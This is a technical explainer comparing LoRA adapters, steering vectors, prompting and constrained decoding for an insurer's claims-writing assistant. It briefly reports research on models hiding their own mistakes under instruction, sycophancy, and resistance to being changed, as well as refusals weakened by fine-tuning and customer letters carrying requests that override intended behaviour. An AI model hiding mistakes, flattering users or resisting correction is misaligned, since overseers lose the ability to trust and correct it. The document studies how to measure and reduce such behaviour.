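s* = θ̄ / ((α/r) σ₁(BA))

σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the added product, and θ̄ depends only on the original weights. For a square matrix, θ̄ is 1 divided by the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the original singular values σᵢ, with z set just above the largest. If θ̄ is 2 and the strongest direction of the update has strength 2.5, then s* is 0.8 and the adapter creates an intruder at its normal strength of 1. Full fine-tuning avoids this by spreading its change over hundreds of directions, each far below the threshold.

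The formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of 9,840 layer scans. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its layers does slightly better, at 83%, although the median is known only after the scans. Better evidence for the formula is that, given one layer with intruders and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

Xie and Alanwar turned this into a cap on α, lowering it in each layer until the strongest direction should end up at 70% of the threshold. They tried it on Mistral-7B, the most fragile of their models, where 91% of layers had intruders after maths training at rank 256. They measured forgetting as the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. The ranges cover several versions of the cap.

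| Training of Mistral-7B | Forgetting | School maths | Commonsense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 4.71 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Strength capped by the rule | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate, no cap | 1.12 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

The original model had scored 62.6% on the commonsense test. The rule cut forgetting by 62%, but halving the learning rate cut it by 76% and scored at least as high on both tests. Lowering α by the same amount in every layer worked about as well as setting it layer by layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, which had forgotten little, the rule changed almost nothing. The rule needs a constant from an earlier training run, so it makes sense for an insurer that sees forgetting to try halving the learning rate first.

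Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that forgetting depends less on rank than on the angle θ between the directions in which two tasks push the weights. Steele proposes the law forgetting = a sin²θ + b. It fits very well on artificial tasks, where forgetting barely changes between ranks 1 and 32. But the fitted a is positive, so tasks that push in unrelated directions interfere more, the opposite of what the paper's derivation suggests.

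The support from real data is weak. On a sequence of image tasks, forgetting was 8.6% at rank 4 and 13.5% at rank 8, which does not suggest that rank is irrelevant. The overall correlation with the angle term was also the opposite of what was predicted. Steele attributes this to differences in task difficulty. The experiments on real data covered only three ranks and small models. There is better evidence that the size of the update causes forgetting than that the angle or rank does, since changing the learning rate or α directly changes forgetting.

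Some methods try to protect old abilities during training. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, estimate how much each adapter weight affects performance on a sample of older data, then penalise changes to the important ones. A single number controls the trade-off between new learning and forgetting. Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, start the adapter from the middle singular directions of each matrix, because training the strongest or the weakest caused more forgetting. Their detailed analysis of the cause uses an image classifier, so their explanation is less certain for text.

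LoRA has best preserved old abilities when the new behaviour is simple. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at maths, science and code. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did while keeping their reasoning close to the original level, and rank 1 was enough. Their explanation is that refusing requires changing only a few directions, while reasoning depends on many, so a small disturbance does little harm to reasoning.

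A neutral tone may be as simple to add as a refusal. But LoRA lost its advantage when Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the safety training on a model whose main ability was following instructions, and the claims assistant depends on that ability. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals the model already had, so the insurer needs to test those too.

### Adapters generated from a description

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. It can produce a LoRA adapter from a written description of a task in a single pass, without training on that task. Developers train the hypernetwork on many tasks for which they have example answers. For each task, it generates the adapter's matrices A and B from the description, and the main model uses them to answer. Developers then backpropagate the error through the adapter to update the hypernetwork, while the main model stays fixed.

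A network that generates adapters has to output many numbers even for a small adapter. A rank-16 adapter for every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million. *Text-to-LoRA* (2025) used one shared network for all layers, and *LatentSkill* (2026) notes that this network did not explicitly model how the layers interact. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the whole adapter together, so that each part can depend on the others. It generates the adapter from a document, and the model then answers questions without the document in its prompt.

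Researchers are now applying the idea to software agents. *LatentSkill* converts written instructions for a skill into an adapter and changes the adapter's strength to control the behaviour. *vSFT* (2026) generates new weight changes from a supervisor's spoken-style corrections, so an agent can improve while it works. It also points out that a developer can store and edit the description as text and generate the adapter only when needed.

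A fair comparison for the insurer is between the generated adapter and a prompt that contains the same description. The adapter has no more information about the task than the prompt does, so its main advantage is a shorter prompt on every claim. Unlike a trained adapter, it hasn't learned from the insurer's own letters. Changing one sentence of the description can change every number in the adapter, so each edit requires a full set of tests.

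### Signs that training has gone wrong

The most common sign of a problem is a training loss that keeps falling while quality on the validation set stops improving, which means the model is memorising its examples. Li and Liang saw this when they made prefixes too long, which lowered the training loss but slightly worsened the test results. The insurer should go back to the saved copy with the best validation score, and add more varied examples if that copy isn't good enough. The validation score should include the judge's ratings and the decisions as well as the loss, because one wrong word in `decision` hardly affects a loss averaged over 200 tokens.

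If the training loss barely falls, the learning rate is probably too low. In the cat experiment, the adapters with the lowest ranks hardly changed at the shared learning rate but did best at their own rates, so raising the rank would have been the wrong fix. Raising the rank makes more sense when the loss falls normally at first and then flattens earlier than it does for a larger adapter.

A loss of general ability can go unnoticed if the insurer tests the model only on claims. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that forgetting could keep growing after accuracy on the new task levelled off. The insurer should therefore test every saved copy on a fixed set of unrelated tasks, such as summarising a long policy, answering general questions and following instructions that never appear in the claims data.

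If those scores drop, an earlier copy or a lower learning rate may fix the problem. Reducing the strength of a separate adapter is quicker to try. In one of Xie and Alanwar's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 6.3 with the adapter at half strength, 7.2 at normal strength and 13.7 at double. Reducing the strength also weakens what the adapter was trained to do, so the insurer has to repeat the tone and decision tests before using the new setting.

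## Adding a vector to the model's internal activations

A steering vector takes less work to make than an adapter, which needs example answers, a search for the right learning rate and several passes through the data. The developer records how the model's activations differ between text that has a property and text that lacks it, then adds that difference to the activations while the model writes. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a vector for Llama 2 7B Chat in under five minutes on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two processors. The weights do not change, so the developer can strengthen the vector for one request and switch it off for the next.

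### From contrasting examples to a vector

To build a vector for neutral tone, the insurer would:

1. Write pairs of explanations for the same claim and the same decision, one neutral and one harsh.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the explanation.
3. Average the neutral activations, average the harsh ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
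4. Add the result, multiplied by a steering strength, to that layer's activations while the model writes new explanations.
5. Repeat at several layers and strengths on claims left out of the pairs, and keep the setting with the best tone among those that leave the text fluent and accurate.

In symbols, with h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations on neutral and harsh text and α for the steering strength:

v = average(h⁺) − average(h⁻)

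h′ = h + αv

The decisions in each pair have to match because the subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two groups. If most of the harsh letters declined a claim and most of the neutral ones approved it, the vector would also push towards approval.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, and three pairs gave these values:

| Claim | Neutral | Harsh | Difference |
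|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Car | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Theft | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Average | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). At a strength of 1, it moves the average harsh activation onto the average neutral one. Suppose the model is about to open a new explanation with either "The" or "You", and its activation is (1, 3). Suppose also that the later layers make the logit of "The" minus the logit of "You" equal to the activation's first number minus its second. Without steering, the difference is −2. At a strength of 1, the activation becomes (3, 4) and the difference −1, so the odds of "The" against "You" rise by a factor of 2.7. At a strength of 4, the activation becomes (9, 7), and "The" is ahead by 2. But none of the examples had an activation near (9, 7), and real layers may respond unpredictably to an activation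 so unlike those they normally process.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as activation addition, which used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to make the vector. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer made GPT-2 XL mention weddings in over 90% of its completions, up from about 2%. Panickssery's team replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions and called the result contrastive activation addition. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. Because the two texts differed only in that letter, subtracting their activations removed most of what was unrelated to the behaviour.

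A few pairs of examples are not enough to build a consistent steering vector. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely with the choice of examples. Separate samples of 200 to 500 examples gave almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

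### Choosing the layer and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues tried adding the vector at every layer, with strengths of −1 and 1, on 50 held-out questions for each behaviour. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The best layer differs between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, it was 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, 2026).

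The effect also depends on the behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding a vector for accepting changes to oneself raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. A vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60 when added and to 0.56 when subtracted.

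Increasing the steering strength eventually damages the writing, so a sweep over strengths needs a rule for when to stop. Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence, then chose the one that scored highest on the desired trait. An insurer could use the same rule and also require accuracy about the claim.

### Other sources of a direction

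A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of tens of thousands. It needs no labelled examples, and many of the directions match a recognisable concept. To steer a model, the developer looks for a direction that fits the wanted behaviour and adds more of it to the activations. The list may not contain a suitable direction, and a direction that responds to a concept in the input may be poor at producing that concept in the output. On AxBench, a benchmark in which models must work given concepts into their answers, a later method of choosing directions raised the autoencoder's score with Gemma 2 9B from 0.19 to 0.55 out of 2.

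One can also train the vector, like an adapter with very few parameters. ReFT-r1 adjusts the vector to make example responses with the desired property more likely. RePS trains on pairs of responses, one with the property and one without, and adjusts the vector to favour the first. On AxBench, both methods score more than twice as high as the difference of means.

The strength matters during training too. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) note that vectors trained at a fixed strength of 1 barely worked, and that developers usually have to search for a new strength for every vector. Their method trains the strength together with the direction, which removes that search. In five of six comparisons on AxBench, it also raised the score of vectors that act on every token.

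### Varying the strength from token to token

The basic method adds the same vector to the model's activations at every token it writes. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured the effect of a written instruction by running a model on the same response with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Unlike the fixed vector, the instruction changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all.

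Their method, PSR, learns to imitate this pattern. It multiplies the vector by a number calculated from each token's own activation:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v either to match the activations that the instruction produced or to make the instructed response more likely. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B followed formatting instructions given only through steering. A judge model scored coherence out of 100.

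| Method | Followed the format | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.4% | 96.6 |
| Same strength, one layer | 13.4% | 96.7 |
| Same strength, all layers | 50.4% | 94.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.1% | 95.5 |
| PSR, all layers | 71.9% | 82.3 |
| Written instruction | 85.7% | 94.8 |
| Written instruction and PSR, one layer | 93.1% | 94.6 |

PSR does much better than a constant vector here, but a plain instruction works better than both. Part of the gap comes from instructions that include a number, such as "include two sections", because one vector for the whole instruction type does not encode the number. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that a single direction could not reproduce the effect of several instruction types on the activations. On personality traits, where a single direction fits better, the best version of PSR scored higher than prompting on all three models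 they tested, and a constant vector in every layer came close.

Another approach steers only the tokens that need it. Herbster and colleagues measure how far each activation lies along the steering direction and set a threshold between the two groups of examples. In the two-number example, the neutral activations lie between 3.1 and 4.5 and the harsh ones between 0.9 and 1.8, so a threshold halfway between the averages is 2.46. The new activation, (1, 3), lies below the threshold at 2.24, and their mirror method moves it to the same distance above, 2.68. A constant vector at strength 1 would have moved it to 4.47, and would have moved tokens that were already neutral by the same amount.

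In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, system prompts told the model to hide a mistake it had made. Constant steering and two conditional methods all raised honesty, to scores between 62 and 77 out of 100, with similar coherence. On tests of general ability, however, the mirror method preserved the most performance and constant steering the least.

### Steering only the prompt

Bao and colleagues go further and leave the generated text alone. Their vector acts on four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt, and affects the answer because every later token attends to them. They checked the cost on a short version of a school maths test, averaging over 50 concepts that the model had to work into its answers:

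| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt asking for the concept | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Vector on every token | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 68.4% | 78.2% |

Forcing references to the Golden Gate Bridge into a calculation is unusually disruptive, and a neutral tone should interfere less with the maths. Still, a loss of 90 points is a strong reason to keep a vector switched off while the model reasons about the claim. Acting on only four tokens has a weakness with long inputs, and insurance claims are often long. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token vector was less successful than the full version at expressing the concept on the two Gemma models, though it did better on Qwen.

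*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) builds the vector into the weights, using a rank-one change to each chosen weight matrix that pushes the layer's typical output in the steering direction. The edited model then runs on ordinary serving software without extra computation. When prompts encouraged Llama 3.1 8B to be sycophantic, ordinary steering reduced its sycophancy score from 92 to 54 and the weight edit reduced it to 15, with almost no change on a test of general knowledge. But a permanent edit affects the `decision` field as well as the `explanation`, so an insurer that wants to change only the tone needs a vector it can switch on partway through the record.

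### How often a vector works

Steering can improve the average result while making many individual cases worse. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question they took the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour, subtracted the logit of the other answer, and tracked this difference as the steering strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5. The difference should rise steadily if steering works, but in several sets it fell for almost half of the questions, which means the vector moved the model away from the behaviour on those questions.

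Some of the variation had nothing to do with the behaviour. Many vectors worked much better when the wanted answer was labelled A than when it was labelled B, or the reverse, even though each set of examples used the two labels equally often for the wanted answer. An insurer's vector might likewise work well on letters about cars and badly on letters about theft, so the insurer should compare results across types of claim.

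Braun and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with 36 question sets and seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none clearly beat the others. The vectors still shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. This counts any fall in the logit difference, however small, so the share of final answers that changed for the worse may be much lower.

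Two measurements on the examples predicted which sets would fail. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In the two-number example, the similarities are 1.00, 0.89 and 0.80, so agreement is high. If the differences pointed in unrelated directions, their average would describe none of them. The second is how well the two groups separate along the vector, measured as the gap between their averages divided by their spread. Sets with high agreement and clear separation had larger effects and fewer wrong-way moves.

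These results came from one model released in 2023, but later work supports them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that both measurements were statistically significant predictors, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found the link with separation across several model families, after controlling for the main confounding factors. Both measurements use activations the developer has already recorded, so the insurer can check them before generating any letters. If agreement is low, "neutral" may cover several things the model represents separately, such as avoiding blame and avoiding slang, and each may need its own vector.

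Changing the prompt can also make a vector less effective. Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and found that vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, especially on Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want steering for behaviour the model does not already show. It makes sense to build the vector with the assistant's real system prompt in place and rebuild it when the prompt changes.

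A method for making steering vectors that works on one model may fail on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their methods, function vectors and task vectors, condense worked examples from a prompt into a vector, so that the model can do the task without the examples. They did not test difference-of-means vectors. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms and naming capital cities. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least 50% or at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples gave.

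| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Even these figures are best cases, because they use the best layer for each combination, and that layer varied widely. Task vectors were more consistent on larger models and worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. The failures had no clear link to differences in architecture. These results are only indirect evidence about a tone vector, but all these methods rely on one vector at one layer to produce a behaviour, and that often failed.

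### What a vector has in common with a prompt

Prompts and steering vectors both work by changing activations, and two studies from 2026 examine when one can replace the other. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start with a single attention head, one of the units that gather information from earlier tokens. For the token it is working on, the head gives each earlier token j a weight aⱼ, which reflects how relevant it is, and reads a value uⱼ from it. The head's output is the weighted average:

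output = Σ aⱼuⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Adding a prompt token p adds aₚuₚ to the top and aₚ to the bottom. Steering the last input token n gives exactly the same output if its new weight and value are:

aₙ′ = aₙ + aₚ

uₙ′ = (aₙuₙ + aₚuₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

If the last token has weight 1 and value 0, and the prompt token would have weight 3 and value 4, the steered token needs weight 4 and value 3. It then adds 12 to the numerator and 4 to the denominator, the same as the two tokens together. A vector that does this exists if some change to the activation alters the token's weight but not its value.

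The proof covers one head and one current token, with the other activations held fixed. When the model moves on to another token, the vector still matches the prompt only if the head's weights respond to the new token in a compatible way. Otherwise there is an error, which grows at most in proportion to how far the new token departs from that condition. In OLMo 3 7B, the errors grew with this distance and with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that a vector can match a prompt across all of a model's heads and layers at once.

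They then tested whether brief steering is enough, using ordinary difference-of-means directions on four models and five tasks. Steering only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to general ability. In one task, the model had to reason through a maths problem before answering in a set format, and early steering still influenced that format. Bao and colleagues had argued that difference-of-means vectors cannot simply be applied to the prompt, because vectors trained for the prompt point in different directions. The disagreement may come from the tasks, since politeness or a final format may need only early steering, while inserting an unrelated concept may need steering for longer.

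Prompt text can also replace a steering vector. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found that optimised prompt text reproduced the effect of an "answer in German" vector almost perfectly, but reproduced another behaviour less well.

For some behaviours, an insurer that uses a closed model loses little by having no access to activations. Tone is probably one of them, since prompting did well on politeness and sentiment in Zhu and Zhu's tests. A vector is more useful when an instruction conflicts with the model's habits or with other text in the prompt. When Bao and colleagues added requests to suppress the wanted concept, prompting was the least robust method, and vectors applied to every token at full strength were the most robust. A customer's letter could contain such a request, deliberately or not. It is still unknown how a vector applied only briefly keeps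 its effect. The changed activations may continue to influence later tokens directly, or the model may be continuing in the style of its first few words.

### Signs of too much steering

Repetition is often the easiest sign of excessive steering to measure. In conversations of 5 to 10 turns, Herbster and colleagues found that constant steering made the model repeat itself heavily, within and across replies, while conditional methods caused much less repetition. They counted sentences that closely resembled an earlier one and four-word sequences that had already appeared. Longer conversations naturally contain more repetition, so these counts need to be compared with those from an unsteered conversation of the same length. They also used the unsteered model, with a good system prompt, to measure how improbable the steered text was. A sharp rise in improbability is a sign that the steering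 strength is too high.

Steering may also make the reply less relevant to the question. When Turner and colleagues steered the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT away from toxic language, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but relevance to the prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329 and the text became less fluent. When Bao and colleagues steered every prompt token of Gemma 2 9B instead of four, the best score for expressing the concept rose from 1.14 to 1.41 out of 2, but the best overall score, which also counts relevance and fluency, fell from 0.92 to 0.71. An explanation can therefore get full marks for neutrality without saying why the insurer declined the claim. The tone judge won't detect this, so a separate check is needed to compare the explanation with the claim.

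A vector applied throughout a record shifts the activations that produce braces and field names, so it can damage the format. Constrained decoding hides this damage because its mask blocks invalid tokens, and the more the mask has to correct, the more it can distort the decision. If increasing the vector's strength lowers the share of valid records without the mask, or the probability the model assigns to permitted tokens before masking, the vector should be weaker or applied only within the explanation.

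## Choosing a method: comparisons on the same tasks

A prompt, an adapter or a steering vector could each make the insurer's explanations more neutral. Most papers test one kind of method on their own tasks and models, so readers can't use their scores to rank the kinds. A few studies since January 2025 have compared several kinds on the same tasks.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, answer ordinary instructions while bringing in a specified concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts, each with 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. If a method had an adjustable strength, they chose the best value for each concept on five instructions and tested it on five others.

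A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f), or 0 if any of the three is 0

A response that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If the 1 drops to 0, the overall score is 0, although the ordinary average would still be 1.33. A response that scores 1 on everything gets 1 overall, so it ranks above a response that is perfect in two respects and fails in the third. This suits the insurer, because a fluent explanation that ignores the claim is useless.

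The table averages the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that prompting and fine-tuning outperform steering. The autoencoder's average implies that more than four in five of its responses got a zero on at least one of the three scores, since any response without a zero scores at least 1 overall. Prompting matched LoReFT on the smaller model and clearly beat it on the larger one, probably because the larger model follows instructions better.

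The line between fine-tuning and steering is less clear than the conclusion suggests. LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. AxBench classifies it as fine-tuning, but a later benchmark classifies it as steering. The table shows a clearer divide between methods that train on example responses and methods that only average activations or pick a ready-made direction.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

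The autoencoder may have done badly partly because its directions had poor labels. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of those directions, and these descriptions often cover particular words but miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) replaced them with tags that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They measured how well each direction's activity predicted each tag, removed rare tags and any directions expected to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these directions scored close to LoRA's result in AxBench.

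The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the autoencoder was tested on its own best-matched tags and LoRA on AxBench's 500 concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the old labels, so the tags were probably easier. Comparing the autoencoder with prompting on the same tags is fairer, and the autoencoder still had the lower overall score. The gap in the concept score had mostly closed, so most of the remaining difference must lie in relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled" damage to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

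### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, a broader benchmark that compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using 15 measures. One is the concept score from AxBench. Eleven track side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, maths, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three cover how well the effect carries over to new languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

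Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a tailored prompt also caused greater side effects, averaged over the eleven measures. The table shows part of this trade-off for 50 concepts. For each model, both columns give the change from the unsteered model on the judge's 0–2 scale. Another language model wrote the tailored prompts. The fixed prompt was a single sentence telling the model to include the concept even if the result made no sense.

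| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: relevance lost | 9B: concept gained | 9B: relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

PSR, which varies a vector's strength from token to token, was the strongest steering method. It beat the tailored prompt on AxBench's overall score for both models, gaining 0.95 against 0.84 on the smaller model and 1.18 against 1.03 on the larger. But of the eleven side effects measured, that score includes only relevance and fluency. Across all eleven measures, six covering all 500 concepts and five covering only 50, PSR lowered the larger model's results by an average of 12 percentage points. Judging by the 50 concepts in the table, relevance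 and fluency account for only about a tenth of that loss.

The steering stayed on during all of these tests, including maths and multiple-choice questions unrelated to the concept. An insurer could probably avoid much of this damage by switching a vector on only inside the `explanation` field.

Yang and colleagues gave all eleven side effects equal weight, which few users would do. To check whether this mattered, they drew a million random sets of weights and looked for any method that beat the tailored prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, they found none in at least 99.8% of draws. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, they found none in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The prompt is therefore a sound choice under most priorities, though someone who needs the concept expressed very strongly might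 reasonably choose PSR despite its side effects.

Two design choices may have weakened the other methods' results. The LoRA adapters had rank 4 and changed only one attention matrix in each of four layers, although Thinking Machines Lab had found that adapters work better on the feed-forward blocks. The single-layer vectors all acted at layer 20, but in AxBench the difference of means scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.18 at layer 20.

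The number of examples mattered a great deal. With 24 labelled examples per concept, PSR raised the larger model's overall score by 0.91 and LoRA raised it by only 0.09. The tailored prompt raised it by 1.06 and needed no examples. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, prompting kept 95% of its English gain on the larger model and all of it on the smaller. The difference of means kept 88% on the larger model and 46% on the smaller.

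These results come from two small models released in 2024. Current models follow instructions much better, which probably favours prompting even more, but nobody has run SteerScope on a leading model. The judge is also imprecise. In a check for AxBench, its scores correlated at 0.58 with those of five human raters, about the same as the raters' agreement with one another (0.57). Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that clearly matched a concept but that the judge scored 0 for that concept. Pushing an unrelated concept into an answer is also a harsher task than keeping a neutral tone, so every method should have smaller side effects for the insurer.

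### Which behaviours suit a vector

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested behaviours closer to tone. They built difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, each from 200 examples, and compared them with a one-line prompt that told the model who it was. A judge model scored each response out of 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

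| Type of behaviour | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. On formatting tasks, vectors produced double spacing well but often did worse than the prompt at writing in capitals.

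The vector's small lead on personality traits is weak evidence for steering, because a one-line prompt is easy to beat. Across all behaviours, steered outputs were also much less relevant (averaging 44.0, against about 80 with prompting) and much less coherent (49.3, against about 88). These averages cover all trials, perhaps including steering strengths that no developer would choose, so a well-tuned vector should reduce relevance and coherence less.

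Bas and Novak also found no link between a vector's success and the gap between its two groups of examples (a correlation of −0.05). Braun and colleagues had found that separation did predict success, but they measured separation as the gap divided by the spread within the groups. The two results are compatible because groups with a large gap between them can still overlap if the examples within each vary just as widely. Braun and colleagues' measure is the better choice for the insurer.

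A neutral tone is more like a personality trait than a specific person such as Marie Curie, so a steering vector could plausibly produce it. The reasons for declining a claim are facts, so they have to come from the policy and the claim documents in the prompt.

### What each method needs and guarantees

The benchmarks compare average quality. A method's requirements and guarantees often settle the choice before quality matters.

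| Method | Examples | Access | Extra work per reply | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None or a few | Text | A longer input | None |
| Constrained decoding | None | Logits, or the provider's format enforcement | Very little | A valid format, if the reply finishes and the engine enforces the whole schema |
| Rejection sampling | None, beyond those needed to test the checker | Finished text | Repeated attempts | Every reply sent has passed the checker |
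| Best of several | Enough to test the judge | Finished text | Several full replies | None |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | None, beyond those needed to test the checker | Logits | Several partial replies at once | Every reply sent has passed the checker |
| Expert and anti-expert | Hundreds of each kind | Logits | Two small models | None |
| LoRA | Hundreds to thousands | Weights | None once merged | None |
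| Steering vector | Hundreds of pairs | Activations | Almost none | None |

Methods that reject bad output can guarantee that it is excluded, but only where their grammar or checker can recognise it. Other methods make bad output less likely without guaranteeing its absence.

### What the leading providers still allow

Customers of closed models can't use several of the methods, as the access column shows. According to its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI now provides token probabilities only when a model answers without reasoning. They are therefore unavailable for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning. With one of these three, the insurer could flag claims where `approve` and `decline` were almost equally likely, but the model would have to answer without reasoning. The guide describes no way to access activations.

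Anthropic has also removed controls. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and two related sampling settings, so customers can't lower the temperature to make its answers more consistent.

Training a closed OpenAI model is no longer realistic for a new project. Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has refused new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Training closes to everyone else on January 6, 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14. An insurer that wants an adapter is therefore better off planning on a model with public weights.

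OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the Decisions API, generally available since October 22, 2026, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into typed answers. OpenAI says it is ten times as fast as its main interface. The insurer could use it to fill the `decision` field and have a stronger model write the explanation. But the smaller model would then be making the more important choice, and the explanation might support a different decision. The insurer would need to give the stronger model the decision and check that the explanation agrees with it.

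### Choices for the claims assistant

The format needs constrained decoding, because no other method in the table guarantees valid JSON with so little overhead. A closed model's structured outputs are enough for a record with two fields. The insurer would need its own decoding engine only if it moved to an open model or wanted a rule the provider's schema can't express.

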